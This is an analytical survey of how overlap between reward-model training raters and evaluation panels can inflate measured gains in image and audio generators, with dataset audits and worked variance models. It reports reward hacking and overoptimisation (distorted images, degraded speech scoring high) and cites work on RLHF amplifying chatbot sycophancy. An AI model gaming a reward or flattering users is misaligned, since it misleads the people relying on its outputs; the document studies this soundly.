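# Rater overlap between reward-model training data and human evaluation in image and audio generation

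## How human raters are used twice: to train the reward and to judge the result

Image and audio generators turn a written prompt into a picture, a spoken sentence or a piece of music. Many developers tune them by collecting people's choices between pairs of outputs (a preference dataset), training a second program to predict those choices (a reward model), and adjusting the generator until its outputs score higher. Then they ask a panel of people whether the outputs have improved.

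Human judgement enters twice, when training raters make the choices that the reward model learns from and when an evaluation panel compares the results. The two groups may be unrelated, or they may be workers on the same platform who follow the same guidelines. Rater overlap is whatever the two groups share. It matters because a reward model can learn the training raters' quirks along with their sense of quality, and a panel with the same quirks may judge outputs that reflect them to be better.

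### From a choice between two images to a verdict

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app in which a user types a prompt, sees two images and either picks one or declares a tie. The app replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. The researchers compiled the logged choices into a preference dataset and used it to train PickScore, a reward model that takes a prompt and an image and returns a number.

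To get from scores to choices, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)) / β))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two outputs, and β sets how noisy the choices are. Suppose image A scores 1.2, image B scores 0.2 and β is 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Noisier raters, with β at 2, would choose A only 62% of the time. If two images had equal scores, each would have a 50% chance.

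PickScore uses the formula with β set to 1, and training penalises bad predictions. The penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the user chose A, and about 1.31 if the user chose B. Training shifts the scores to make the choices people made more probable, counting a tie as half a vote for each image. The formula doesn't identify the rater, so votes from someone who loves fantasy art and someone who can't stand it affect the same score, which ends up wherever it best fits the mixture of people who voted.

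*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes two main ways to use the reward score. The first takes fewer resources and leaves the generator unchanged. It produces several images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, a method known as best-of-n sampling. The second uses reinforcement learning to change the generator so that its average reward rises, while a penalty keeps it close to the original model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models produce every output with the same probability and grows as those probabilities become more different.

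In the last step, a panel of people judges the results. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts, used PickScore to select the best image for each prompt, and asked people to compare it with one from the plain generator. The panel preferred PickScore's selection 71.4% of the time, a figure known as a win rate.

In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) tuned the generator itself, Stable Diffusion 2.1, on a reward that combined the reward models PickScore and ImageReward. Three annotators then compared 60 sets of its images with the untuned model's, judging prompt match and image quality separately. After reinforcement learning, the images matched their prompts much better but looked somewhat worse, a difference that a single overall win rate would have hidden.

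### What changes for sound

Listeners have to hear two clips one after the other, so they can't compare them at a glance as viewers can with two pictures. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where visitors vote between two generated tracks. Visitors can vote only after hearing at least four seconds of each track, and the site hides the tracks' lengths.

The order in which raters judge items can also affect their scores. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 US workers from the recruitment platform Prolific rate chatbot answers, either as text or read aloud by a synthetic voice. Coming second raised an answer's score by about 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. The shift was no larger for audio than for text, so it probably comes from presenting items in sequence, which is unavoidable only for sound.

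Speech researchers also tend to have listeners rate each clip from 1 to 5, instead of choosing between clips, and average the ratings into a mean opinion score (MOS). A program can replace the listeners here too. *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) used UTMOS, a predictor of MOS, as the reward for tuning a speech generator. The training raters are then the listeners whose scores were used to train UTMOS, and the people tuning the generator may never have had contact with them.

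MOS figures are hard to compare across tests. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) explains that listeners tend to spread their ratings across the scale whatever clips a test contains, and that their standard for "excellent" rises as they hear better systems. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) partly avoids this problem by converting speech ratings into pairs, the same form as the image choices above.

### Overoptimisation

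A reward model is an approximation, so tuning against it also favours outputs that it scores highly by mistake. Overoptimisation is tuning so far that the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then tuned against a smaller model while tracking the gold score.

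For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve d(a − bd), which rises to a peak and then falls. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are fitted constants. Random error in the small model cannot easily explain the fall. If the model's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, true quality would still rise by half of any gain in score.

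In this design, the gold model both supplied the training labels and judged the result, so the rater overlap was total. Such an experiment can show that a reward model fails to copy its rater, but not that the rater is flawed.

There are examples in both image and speech generation. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned an image generator on HPS, a reward model of human preference, and got over-saturated colours. They found distorted and duplicated objects with every reward they tried. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) includes an example from a generator tuned on HPSv3, a later version of HPS. Given a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the image still scored high.

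In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) tuned a speech generator on the quality predictor SCOREQ and drove that score close to its optimum. The score from a separate predictor, not used in the tuning, fell from 4.51 to 1.26. The system's Elo rating, a chess-style ranking computed from comparisons by thirty human raters, also dropped from 2098 to 1675. Raters can easily hear damage this large, but a bias that they find pleasing would not show up in their comparisons as a drop in quality.

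### Four levels of overlap

The overlap is closest when someone whose choices trained the reward model also votes in the test. Kirstain and colleagues split their training and test data by prompt, not by user, so one person's choices could appear in both.

Two groups of raters with no members in common may still come from the same rater pool, such as one platform's workers or one app's users. *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) gathered choices on 2,520 pairs of music clips through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. If a developer trained a reward model on those choices and then hired other Mechanical Turk workers as judges, the judges would be held-out raters because they contributed nothing to the training data, but they would come from the same pool as the raters who did.

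Two groups of raters can overlap demographically even if they are different people recruited on different platforms. In *MOS-Bias*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that men give speech higher scores than women do, especially on poor recordings, and that MOS predictors trained on pooled scores from both give predictions closer to men's scores. Such a predictor would presumably agree more with a mostly male panel than with a mostly female one, wherever the panel was recruited.

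Instructions can also overlap. Kim, Jeong and colleagues told their benchmark's annotators to prioritize the match between text and image. They suspect this is why the tuned generator improved on matching but lost image quality. Their final panel caught the loss because it rated quality separately, but a panel following the original guideline might well have missed it.

Small differences in wording can change how raters score. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) reports a listening test with "anchors", clips deliberately degraded to mark the low end of the scale. One group of listeners scored muffled clips much lower when they served as anchors than when similar clips were ordinary test items, apparently because the training session had mentioned anchors by name.

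These levels come apart in practice. Suppose workers on platform X labelled the training data:

| Evaluation panel | People | Pool | Demographics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the same workers, with a new question | shared | shared | similar | different |
| New workers from X, of another age group, with a new question | different | shared | different | different |
| Workers from platform Y, matched on age, gender and country, with a new question | different | different | similar | different |
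| Retired musicians from a local choir, with the original guideline | different | different | different | shared |

A developer who reports that "no rater took part in both stages" has ruled out only the overlap of people.

### What goes into a judgement

Whether any of this affects a result depends on what a rating contains. For one person and one output, it helps to think of a sum:

rating = common quality + shared bias + pool-specific taste + individual taste + noise

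Common quality is what the evaluation is meant to measure, such as whether a hand has five fingers or a listener can make out a sentence. Shared bias is a tendency in most people, whatever their pool, to reward something else. Length may be an example, since Broukhim and colleagues' raters gave longer answers higher marks in both text and audio. Pool-specific taste is common within one pool but not among people in general. Individual taste is one person's consistent preference, and noise is whatever changes when the same person answers again.

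Psychologists can separate some of these parts by having people rate everything twice. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 faces twice, a week apart. Among those told to follow their own taste, agreement about which artworks were better accounted for 16% of the variation in ratings, stable personal preferences for particular works for 47%, and unexplained error for 23%. For faces, agreement accounted for 45% and personal preferences for 26%.

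Preferences for voices look more like preferences for art. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) asked 62 people how much they liked recordings of 22 trained singers, who sang and spoke the same material in five styles, from lullaby to opera aria. Preferences varied greatly between listeners in every style, and the group's average favourites only partly matched across styles.

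The agreed portion in such studies still combines different things. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* points out that if every judge finds smiling faces more attractive, smiling counts as shared taste. The calculation is the same whether a smile is part of beauty or a distraction from it. Leder and colleagues' raters were mostly psychology students in Vienna, so the agreed portion also includes any taste peculiar to that group.

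Isolating tastes specific to one pool of raters requires a second pool. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, analysed 553 people's ratings of artworks and found that 28% leaned the opposite way from the group as a whole on abstract versus figurative art. That share was much smaller when a different sample judged the same artworks, so the difference came from the raters.

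Hiring more raters reduces the effect of individual taste and noise, which largely cancel in an average. In Broukhim and colleagues' audio test, the reliability of a single rater was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the average of about nine raters reached 0.81. But common quality, shared bias and pool-specific taste remain in the average however many people rate.

Some of the apparent noise in ratings may not average out either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent answers in ratings of text leaned in particular directions instead of scattering evenly.

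A reward model fitted to thousands of human choices combines quality, biases that raters generally share, and preferences specific to its rater pool into a single score, so tuning optimizes for all three. A panel from the same pool would tend to reward all three. A panel from a different pool would have its own specific preferences instead of the training pool's, but it would still have the shared biases. This is an inference from how the components combine; no known study has measured the effect directly in image or audio generation.

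A panel that shares people, a rater pool, demographics or instructions with the training raters may approve of biases that the generator learned from those raters. One solution is to use separate raters, so that a taste peculiar to the training pool doesn't affect the final test. Another is to draw judges from the population the generator will serve, even if the training raters also came from it. New raters may still bring the same biases, in which case the evaluation task has to change.

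## Who labelled the training data and who judged the tuned generators

Four public preference datasets recur in research on image generators: Pick-a-Pic, ImageRewardDB and two editions of the Human Preference Dataset, HPD v2 and HPD v3. Volunteers made the choices in Pick-a-Pic, and paid annotators made most of those in the other three. As far as their papers show, each team tested its reward model on choices from the rater pool that had supplied its training data. The panels that later judged tuned generators are harder to trace, because researchers often describe them in one sentence or not at all.

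### Pick-a-Pic: volunteers from social media

Kirstain and colleagues found users for their app through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. They wanted people who were making images for their own pleasure, so they didn't pay them. Users logged in with a Gmail or Discord account. The researchers banned anyone who generated sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, ran several copies of the app at once or judged implausibly fast. They also capped each user at 1,000 interactions and occasionally raised that cap. They describe no entry test or scoring criteria, so a user could prefer an image for any reason.

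The training set used in the paper holds 583,747 choices by 4,375 users on 37,523 prompts, an average of about 133 choices and eight or nine prompts per user. For validation and testing, the researchers drew 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, split them evenly between the two sets, and kept one choice per prompt. They removed all other choices on those prompts from the training data.

This stops one heavy user from dominating the test. But the split was by prompt, so test users' other choices could stay in the training data. At average rates of use, many of these users would have had dozens of choices there. The test therefore measures how well PickScore handles new prompts from a familiar group of users. Kirstain and colleagues kept anonymised user IDs, which should let someone redo the split by user and measure how much accuracy falls for users the model wasn't trained on.

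### ImageRewardDB: annotators who agreed with the researchers

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, hired their raters through a professional annotation company. Applicants studied a guideline with worked examples and took a test. The researchers compared the answers with their own and with the annotators' majority view, and rejected applicants who agreed too little. Of the raters they kept, 95.8% had at least a college-level education.

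One annotator handled each prompt and its four to nine images. The annotator scored every image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity (whether objects look as they should) and its overall quality, flagged problems such as malformed bodies, and then ranked the images. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the scores. Inspectors checked each annotation and reassigned invalid ones to someone else. After two months the team had 136,892 pairs of compared images for 8,878 prompts.

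The researchers' own taste also influenced the test set. They took its 466 prompts from annotators who agreed with them more than the others did, and trained on the rest. They don't say whether those annotators had also labelled some of the training prompts. Even if none had, the test favours a reward model that agrees with people who judge as the researchers do.

That selection could matter because raters often disagreed. On a separate set of 778 pairs, two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time and two researchers 71.2%, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

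### HPD v2: one team of contractors

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) used 57 contractors to build the second Human Preference Dataset, described in *Human Preference Score v2*. Fifty labelled images and seven checked the labelling. Candidates ranked 300 groups of images as a trial, and the checkers compared the candidates' top choices with their own. A candidate who often disagreed with the checkers could still get the job by explaining the choices well. The team hired 61% of candidates. None of the 57 contractors had special training in art, and 37 were between 25 and 35.

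The training set contains 107,515 groups of four images. One labeller ranked each group, and each ranking yields six pairwise comparisons, for a total of 645,090. The test set has 400 groups of nine or ten images, with ten labellers for each group.

Wu and colleagues do not mention a separate team for labelling the test set. They collected the test choices first and the training choices afterwards, all within twelve weeks in the spring of 2023, with a labelling staff of 50. Ten labellers are a fifth of that staff, so it's very likely that most of the people in the test also labelled training images. The researchers did not record who made which choice, so nobody can confirm this from the dataset or redo the split by person, as they might with Pick-a-Pic.

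Wu and colleagues also used the test set to tune their reward model, HPS v2. They searched for the training settings that gave the highest test accuracy and reported that accuracy, 83.3%, as the result. This inflates the figure, but probably not by much, since accuracy stayed between 82.9% and 83.3% when they varied the learning rate (the size of each training step) nearly fourfold. A larger uncertainty is whether the model would do as well on people outside the annotation team. The researchers warn that the dataset may carry the biases of its 57 annotators.

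### HPD v3: annotators who agreed with artists

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested candidate annotators' taste against that of professional artists. Twenty artists judged 600 pairs of images, and each candidate had to agree with them on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random from that set.

A test like this removes careless people, but also careful people whose preferences differ from the artists'. By the binomial formula, someone who would agree with the artists on 80% of all such pairs passes 63% of the time. The pass rate falls to 24% for someone who would agree on 70%, 5% for someone who would agree on 60%, and less than 1% for someone choosing at random. The resulting pool therefore leans towards the artists' preferences, whatever the applicants were like.

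Nine to 19 annotators judged each pair, and the researchers trained their reward model, HPSv3, only on pairs where confidence in the majority choice exceeded 95%. Discarding contested pairs, like averaging over more raters, removes much of the noise and individual taste but keeps any bias that nearly all the annotators share.

A crowdsourcing firm, Fuxi Youling, supplied the annotators for *HPSv3*. According to the paper's supplement, 56% were women and 89% were between 18 and 40, and they included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. The supplement describes the split between training and test data by image source. For example, images from the generators CogView4 and PixArt-Σ appear only in the test set. The supplement doesn't mention holding out any annotators.

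HPSv3 was also trained on preferences collected outside the project. Only 43% of its 1.52 million training pairs came from the new annotators. Another 350,000 came from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPD v2, and 120,000 from ImageRewardDB. The remaining 150,000 were choices that users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, had made among its outputs. A panel drawn from any of these five pools would overlap with part of the training data. If the panel came from one of the four outside pools, the overlap would cover at most about a quarter of the pairs.

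### Overlap between the datasets

The three paid pools were recruited separately but have similarities. Xu and colleagues gave their annotators Chinese machine translations of the prompts. Wu and colleagues paid their contractors in Chinese yuan and warned them that machine translation can garble names. A developer who trained on one of these datasets and recruited judges from the other's pool would get different people with a different employer, but the two groups would probably come from the same country and read the same language.

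The instructions were also similar. Xu and colleagues told annotators that fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than a close match to the prompt. Ma and colleagues told theirs to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics and not to judge by the match alone. HPD v2's guideline also put appearance ahead of the match in many cases where the two conflicted. A panel following any of these guidelines would tend to forgive an attractive image for leaving out part of the prompt, even if none of its members had labelled the training data. Pick-a-Pic's users had no such guideline, but they had written the prompts themselves and knew what they wanted to see.

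### Who judged the outputs

Kirstain and colleagues describe the panel that judged PickScore's selections as experts, but a footnote explains that they were the authors' friends and colleagues, as were the human experts whose accuracy the team compared with PickScore's. They were recruited differently from the app's users, but the authors had advertised the app widely on social media, and some of their friends may well have tried it, a possibility the paper doesn't address.

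Xu and colleagues used several panels. They judged the images themselves when ranking six existing generators. They also tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a method they call reward feedback learning (ReFL), which works because the reward model can score a nearly finished image. ReFL stops generation at a random late point, predicts the final image, scores it and adjusts the generator to raise the score.

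People then ranked the tuned generator's images against those from the original and from other tuning methods, using the same form as the training annotators. The tuned version beat the original in 58.8% of comparisons on prompts from real users. Xu and colleagues don't say whether these people came from the annotation company, their own team or elsewhere.

The omission matters more for another of their comparisons. They tuned the same generator separately on three reward models, and annotators again ranked the results. The version tuned on ImageReward beat the original in 58.4% of comparisons, against 56.9% for PickScore and 52.9% for the first edition of HPS. If the judges came from ImageReward's own annotators, or had learned its guideline, they may have favoured the version tuned to preferences like their own. The lead over PickScore is only 1.5 points, so a slight bias of this kind could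 account for it, as could chance.

In the same set of experiments, judges following the training guideline could still see that images had got worse, so shared instructions don't hide every fault. Xu and colleagues also tested RAFT, a method that generates many images, keeps those the reward model scores highest, trains the generator on them and repeats. After one round, judges preferred the tuned generator's images to the original's 49.9% of the time. That fell to 30.9% after two rounds and 21.0% after three. This looks like overoptimisation, although training a generator repeatedly on its own output may have caused some of the decline.

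Ma and colleagues ran a human study on 100 pairs of images, comparing HPSv3 with ImageReward as the scorer in the same procedure. They used the scorer to pick the best of four generators for a prompt and then to refine its image over several rounds, keeping the highest-scoring version each time. Judges preferred the HPSv3 results in 87% of cases, but the paper gives no information about the judges. When the team later tuned a generator on HPSv3 by reinforcement learning, they used no panel and presented example images with their own reading of them.

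### A panel from a different pool

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest separation between labellers and judges. Its method, Diffusion-KTO, needs no reward model. It sorts individual images into desirable and undesirable ones, then trains the generator to make desirable images more likely and undesirable images less likely. The researchers applied it to a later version of Pick-a-Pic and counted an image as desirable if a user had preferred it at least once.

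The researchers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw a prompt and two images side by side, in random order and without being told which methods had made them, and answered the question "Which image do you prefer given the prompt?" The instructions suggested criteria such as detail, art quality, match to the prompt and absence of extra limbs. The 100 prompts came from the HPS v2 benchmark because the researchers had found some of Pick-a-Pic's prompts inappropriate.

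The workers preferred Diffusion-KTO to the untuned generator 75% of the time and to Diffusion-DPO, an earlier method that learns directly from pairs of images, 69% of the time. The study gathered 300 responses in total. If that means 100 for each of its three comparisons, the 69% has a margin of error of about nine points and is still clearly above half.

Paid workers on Mechanical Turk and volunteers from social media are different groups, so a taste peculiar to Pick-a-Pic's users can't easily explain these wins. That explanation is especially weak for the comparison with Diffusion-DPO, which was also trained on Pick-a-Pic. Preferences shared by both groups, such as a liking for extra detail, could still have contributed.

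### When the judge is another reward model

Researchers often evaluate generators with a reward model instead of a human panel, and the model's scores reflect the preferences of the people who labelled its training data. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, so when it scores a generator tuned on Pick-a-Pic, the tuning and the evaluation both depend on much the same raters.

Li and colleagues' results allow a rough check on how much this matters. On the HPS v2 prompts, they counted how often each reward model scored Diffusion-KTO's image above the untuned generator's:

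| Judge | Whose choices it reflects | Preference for Diffusion-KTO |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic's volunteers | 77.7% |
| ImageReward | an annotation company's staff | 74.3% |
| HPS v2 | 57 contractors | 53.6% |
| Human panel, on 100 of the prompts | Mechanical Turk workers | 75% |

If rater overlap had greatly inflated PickScore's figure, the evaluators with no link to Pick-a-Pic should have produced much lower ones. Only HPS v2 did, while the figures from ImageReward and the human panel were within a few points of PickScore's. The three reward models also differ in design and amount of training data, so HPS v2's low figure may have nothing to do with its raters. Any inflation from the shared rater pool was probably small here.

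### Sound

For speech generators tuned on SCOREQ or UTMOS, the training raters are the listeners whose ratings were used to train those predictors. They may have given those ratings years earlier and for a different purpose. Establishing whether any of them also served on a later panel that judged the tuned generator requires knowing how both groups were recruited.

The music preferences in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* came from Mechanical Turk, where Li and colleagues also recruited their image judges. A Mechanical Turk panel counts as independent when it judges a generator trained on Pick-a-Pic, but it would come from the same pool as the training labellers if it judged a music generator trained on the music preferences.

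### The evaluations by level of overlap

The table below lists the image evaluations by the four levels of overlap. It includes the accuracy tests of the reward models because developers rely on those tests when choosing what to tune on. "Not reported" means the account of the evaluation gives no information about overlap.

| Evaluation | Judges | People | Pool | Demographics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
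| Accuracy of PickScore | app users | probably some shared | shared | similar | shared |
| Images selected by PickScore | authors' friends and colleagues | not reported | different | not reported | similar |
| Accuracy of ImageReward | annotators who agreed most with the researchers | not reported | shared | similar | shared |
| Generator tuned on ImageReward | unspecified annotators | not reported | not reported | not reported | shared |
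| Accuracy of HPS v2 | ten contractors per group of images | probably mostly shared | shared | similar | shared |
| Accuracy of HPSv3 | nine to 19 annotators per pair | not reported | probably shared | probably similar | probably shared |
| Images selected by HPSv3 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Diffusion-KTO | Mechanical Turk workers | not reported, but unlikely | different | not reported | similar question, different wording |

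Rater overlap is greatest in the tests of reward models. This is reasonable for checking whether a model has captured its raters' choices, but a high score on these tests doesn't show that other people would agree. Among the panels that judged generated images, only Diffusion-KTO's clearly came from a separate public pool.

### The datasets in current research

Recent papers still use these datasets and reward models. In *SIPO*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) used Pick-a-Pic to study why preference tuning becomes unstable, and HPS v2 to track whether the generator was getting better or worse. In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) present the best PickScore in every setting as evidence for their method, alongside human evaluations. Hong and colleagues' (2026) over-saturated images came from tuning on a model in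 the HPS family.

A few thousand volunteers and 57 contractors, most of whom made their choices in 2023, therefore still help decide which new methods look successful. They can influence the results through the training data, the automatic score or both. A human panel recruited elsewhere may be the only part of an evaluation they haven't influenced.

### What to make of a silent paper

When researchers don't say where their judges came from, readers can't tell whether some of those judges also labelled the reward model's training data. Many developers download a reward model that someone else trained and have no list of its raters to check their judges against. They could still report how they recruited the judges and what they asked them, and they could ask the judges whether they had ever used the Pick-a-Pic app or worked for the annotation company.

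When a paper doesn't report whether the same people labelled the training data and judged the outputs, readers can sometimes infer it. The size of HPD v2's team and the dates it worked make shared raters likely, even without a record of who judged what. Recruitment through two unrelated channels makes shared raters unlikely, though the two groups may still be similar in age, country or taste. If a team publishes both its guideline for labelling training data and its evaluation panel's instructions, readers can compare the wording.

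Even firm evidence of overlap wouldn't show that a result is wrong. The friends of Kirstain and colleagues might have preferred PickScore's selections because the images were better, and strangers might have preferred them too. Measuring how much of a win rate comes from overlap requires showing the same images to a second panel without that overlap.

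## The case for separate raters: a shared pool can hide a learned bias

A second panel is worth paying for only if there is reason to expect it to disagree with the first. The argument that it will has three premises:

1. A reward model learns the specific taste of the training pool along with common quality.
2. Tuning pushes the generator towards that taste.
3. A panel from the same pool counts the result as an improvement where other people would not.

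Suppose the training raters came from a platform whose workers like glossy, dramatically lit pictures. The reward model scores gloss highly, the tuned generator produces more of it, and new workers from the same platform honestly prefer the glossier image. The developer gets a high win rate but has no way to tell how much of it is due to gloss.

The first premise holds because averaging over more raters does not remove the taste they share. For text, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a systematic shift in raters' choices can carry through to the reward model and the tuned model. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) models each Pick-a-Pic user's taste as a part common to all users plus a personal deviation. For users with 31 to 60 training choices, personal weights predicted 77.1% of new choices correctly, compared with 69.3% for a single set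 of weights shared by all users. An ordinary reward model has only a single set, which absorbs whatever tastes Pick-a-Pic's users have in common.

A theorem supports the second premise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines why chatbots agree with users' false beliefs, but its result covers any measurable trait of an output. Under light tuning with a KL penalty, the trait's average changes by the strength of the tuning times the covariance between the trait and the reward, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule. If the reward model favours gloss, and glossy outputs don't lose as much reward for other reasons, tuning produces more gloss.

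The third premise is nearly true by definition, since a pool-specific taste is one that people elsewhere lack. How much it matters for human panels is an open question, but a text study offers a parallel, with language models as both teachers and judges. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts, trained one copy of a small model on each set of answers, and used both teachers to compare the copies. Each teacher favoured its own student. The bias score was 23.6%, which for two evenly matched students would mean each teacher picked its own about 62% of the time. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the teachers' series, and to 2.8% when they came from a different series of the same family. One pair of teachers, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, showed almost no bias.

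In a variant closer to reward tuning, the teachers only chose between pairs of answers, and the students learned from those choices. The score was 5.2%, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53% for evenly matched students. Even this may overstate the effect in a human pool, because each teacher was the only rater in its training pool and also served as the judge.

### How much a shared pool adds

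A small model shows what the effect depends on. Write the reward model's score for an output as

r = q + t + e

where q is common quality, t is the training pool's taste and e is the reward model's own error, which no rater shares. Shared bias would add the same amount to every panel's verdict, so the model omits it. Assume that q, t and e are normally distributed and vary independently from one output to the next. Their variances (squared standard deviations) then add up to the variance of r.

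Suppose tuning or selection raises the average reward by m standard deviations. Keeping the best of about 27 images gives m = 2, and keeping the best of 100, as in the PickScore test, gives about 2.5.

The panel judges by q + t′, where t′ is its own taste. On average, its judgement rises by Cov(q + t′, r)/Var(r) per unit of reward, the slope of an ordinary regression line. The reward has risen by m × SD(r), so the panel sees a gain of m × Cov(q + t′, r)/SD(r).

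If the panel comes from the training pool, t′ is the same as t and the covariance is Var q + Var t. If it comes from elsewhere, and its taste varies as much as the training pool's and has a correlation of ρ with it, the covariance is Var q + ρ Var t. This gives:

gain seen by the same pool = m(Var q + Var t)/SD(r)

gain seen by another pool = m(Var q + ρ Var t)/SD(r)

Gao and colleagues derive a similar formula with a single noise term, and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses such a formula to relate a reward model's accuracy to the true gain. Splitting the noise into t and e matters here because a panel can share a taste (t) but not a program's error (e).

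This example uses variances of 1 for quality, 0.5 for taste and 0.5 for error, with m = 2, so SD(r) is √2, or about 1.41. The last column gives the gains as win rates against the untuned generator, assuming that the panel's votes contain no noise and that tuning shifts the averages without changing the spread.

| Correlation between the two pools' tastes | Gain the panel sees | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
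| 1 (same pool) | 2.12 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 85% |
| 0 (unrelated) | 1.41 | 79% |
| −0.5 | 1.06 | 73% |

Common quality actually rose by 1.41. The unrelated panel estimates this gain correctly, the same pool overstates it by half, and a panel with opposed tastes understates it. All four panels prefer the tuned generator, so a developer deciding only whether to release it would reach the same decision with any of them.

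### When the panel approves of a decline

The result changes if taste and quality conflict. Suppose the pool likes ornate images, and this generator tends to botch hands and faces when it adds ornament. Let the standard deviation be 1 for quality and 1.5 for taste, their correlation −0.8, and the error variance 0.15. The covariance of quality and taste is then −1.2, and the variance of the reward is 1 + 2.25 − 2.4 + 0.15 = 1.

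With m at 2, common quality changes by 2 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.4 and taste by 2 × (2.25 − 1.2) = 2.1. Raters from the same pool add the two and report a gain of 1.7. They prefer the tuned generator 90% of the time, while someone judging by quality alone would prefer it 39% of the time.

Quality falls only if its correlation with taste is below −SD(q)/SD(t), which is −0.67 here. This is a demanding condition because it can be met only where taste varies more than quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses a normally distributed goal and a metric whose discrepancy from the goal may be correlated with it. The paper shows that raising the metric also raises the goal if the goal varies more than the discrepancy. In this example, the discrepancy (taste plus error) has a variance of 2.4, so that guarantee doesn't apply.

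The example also requires the pool's overall judgement to have run slightly against common quality before any tuning, with a correlation of −0.22. That would be odd for a poor generator, which makes many broken images that almost everyone dislikes. It is easier to imagine for a good generator, since raters choose mostly on style when nearly every image has sound anatomy. Tuning can't improve anatomy much at that point either, because by Shapira and colleagues' formula, the change in a yes-or-no trait is proportional to the share of outputs that have it times the share that don't.

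### Reusing the same people

Individual taste also enters the reward model, but its effect shrinks as the number of raters grows. Suppose N training raters contribute equally and each has individual tastes with variance V, independent of everyone else's. The reward then includes the average of those tastes, which has variance V/N. If the same people serve as judges, the covariance between their verdict and the reward rises by V/N, and the gain they see rises by m(V/N)/SD(r). Both increases are the same for a panel of any size if all its members were training raters, and half as large if half of them are new.

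V can be large. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, two people's beauty ratings for a standard set of images had an average correlation of about 0.40, which leaves about 60% of the variation to private taste and noise. Only the taste carries over when the same person rates again. Bruder and colleagues describe a measure called the beholder index, which is private taste's share of the variation that isn't noise. Leder and colleagues' figures for abstract art give an index of 0.75.

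In the first worked example, members of the pool share a variance of 1.5 (quality plus taste), so a V of 2 is roughly in line with the beauty ratings. The extra gains are then:

| Training raters | V/N | Added by reusing the same people | Added by sharing a pool, compared with an unrelated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 50, as in HPD v2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| 4,375, as in Pick-a-Pic | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.71 |

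For a team of five, reusing the raters is nearly as harmful as sharing the pool. With thousands of raters, reusing the same people makes no practical difference, so replacing them with new raters from the same platform would achieve very little. In line with this, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that held-out labellers from the same vendors favoured the tuned model about as often as the training labellers did.

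A head count can mislead, however, when a few people do most of the work. If rater i supplies a share wᵢ of the data, the variance of the weighted average is V times the sum of the squared shares. The dataset behaves as if it came from this many equal contributors:

effective N = 1/(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) advise keeping test annotators out of the training set. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, they report the share of examples written by each of the five busiest workers in three text datasets. In CommonsenseQA, they wrote 17.1%, 14.5%, 13.8%, 13.6% and 10.8%. The squares of these shares add up to 0.0995, so the effective number of workers is at most 10, although 132 took part. The same calculation gives at most 13 of 84 for OpenBookQA and 75 of 380 for MNLI.

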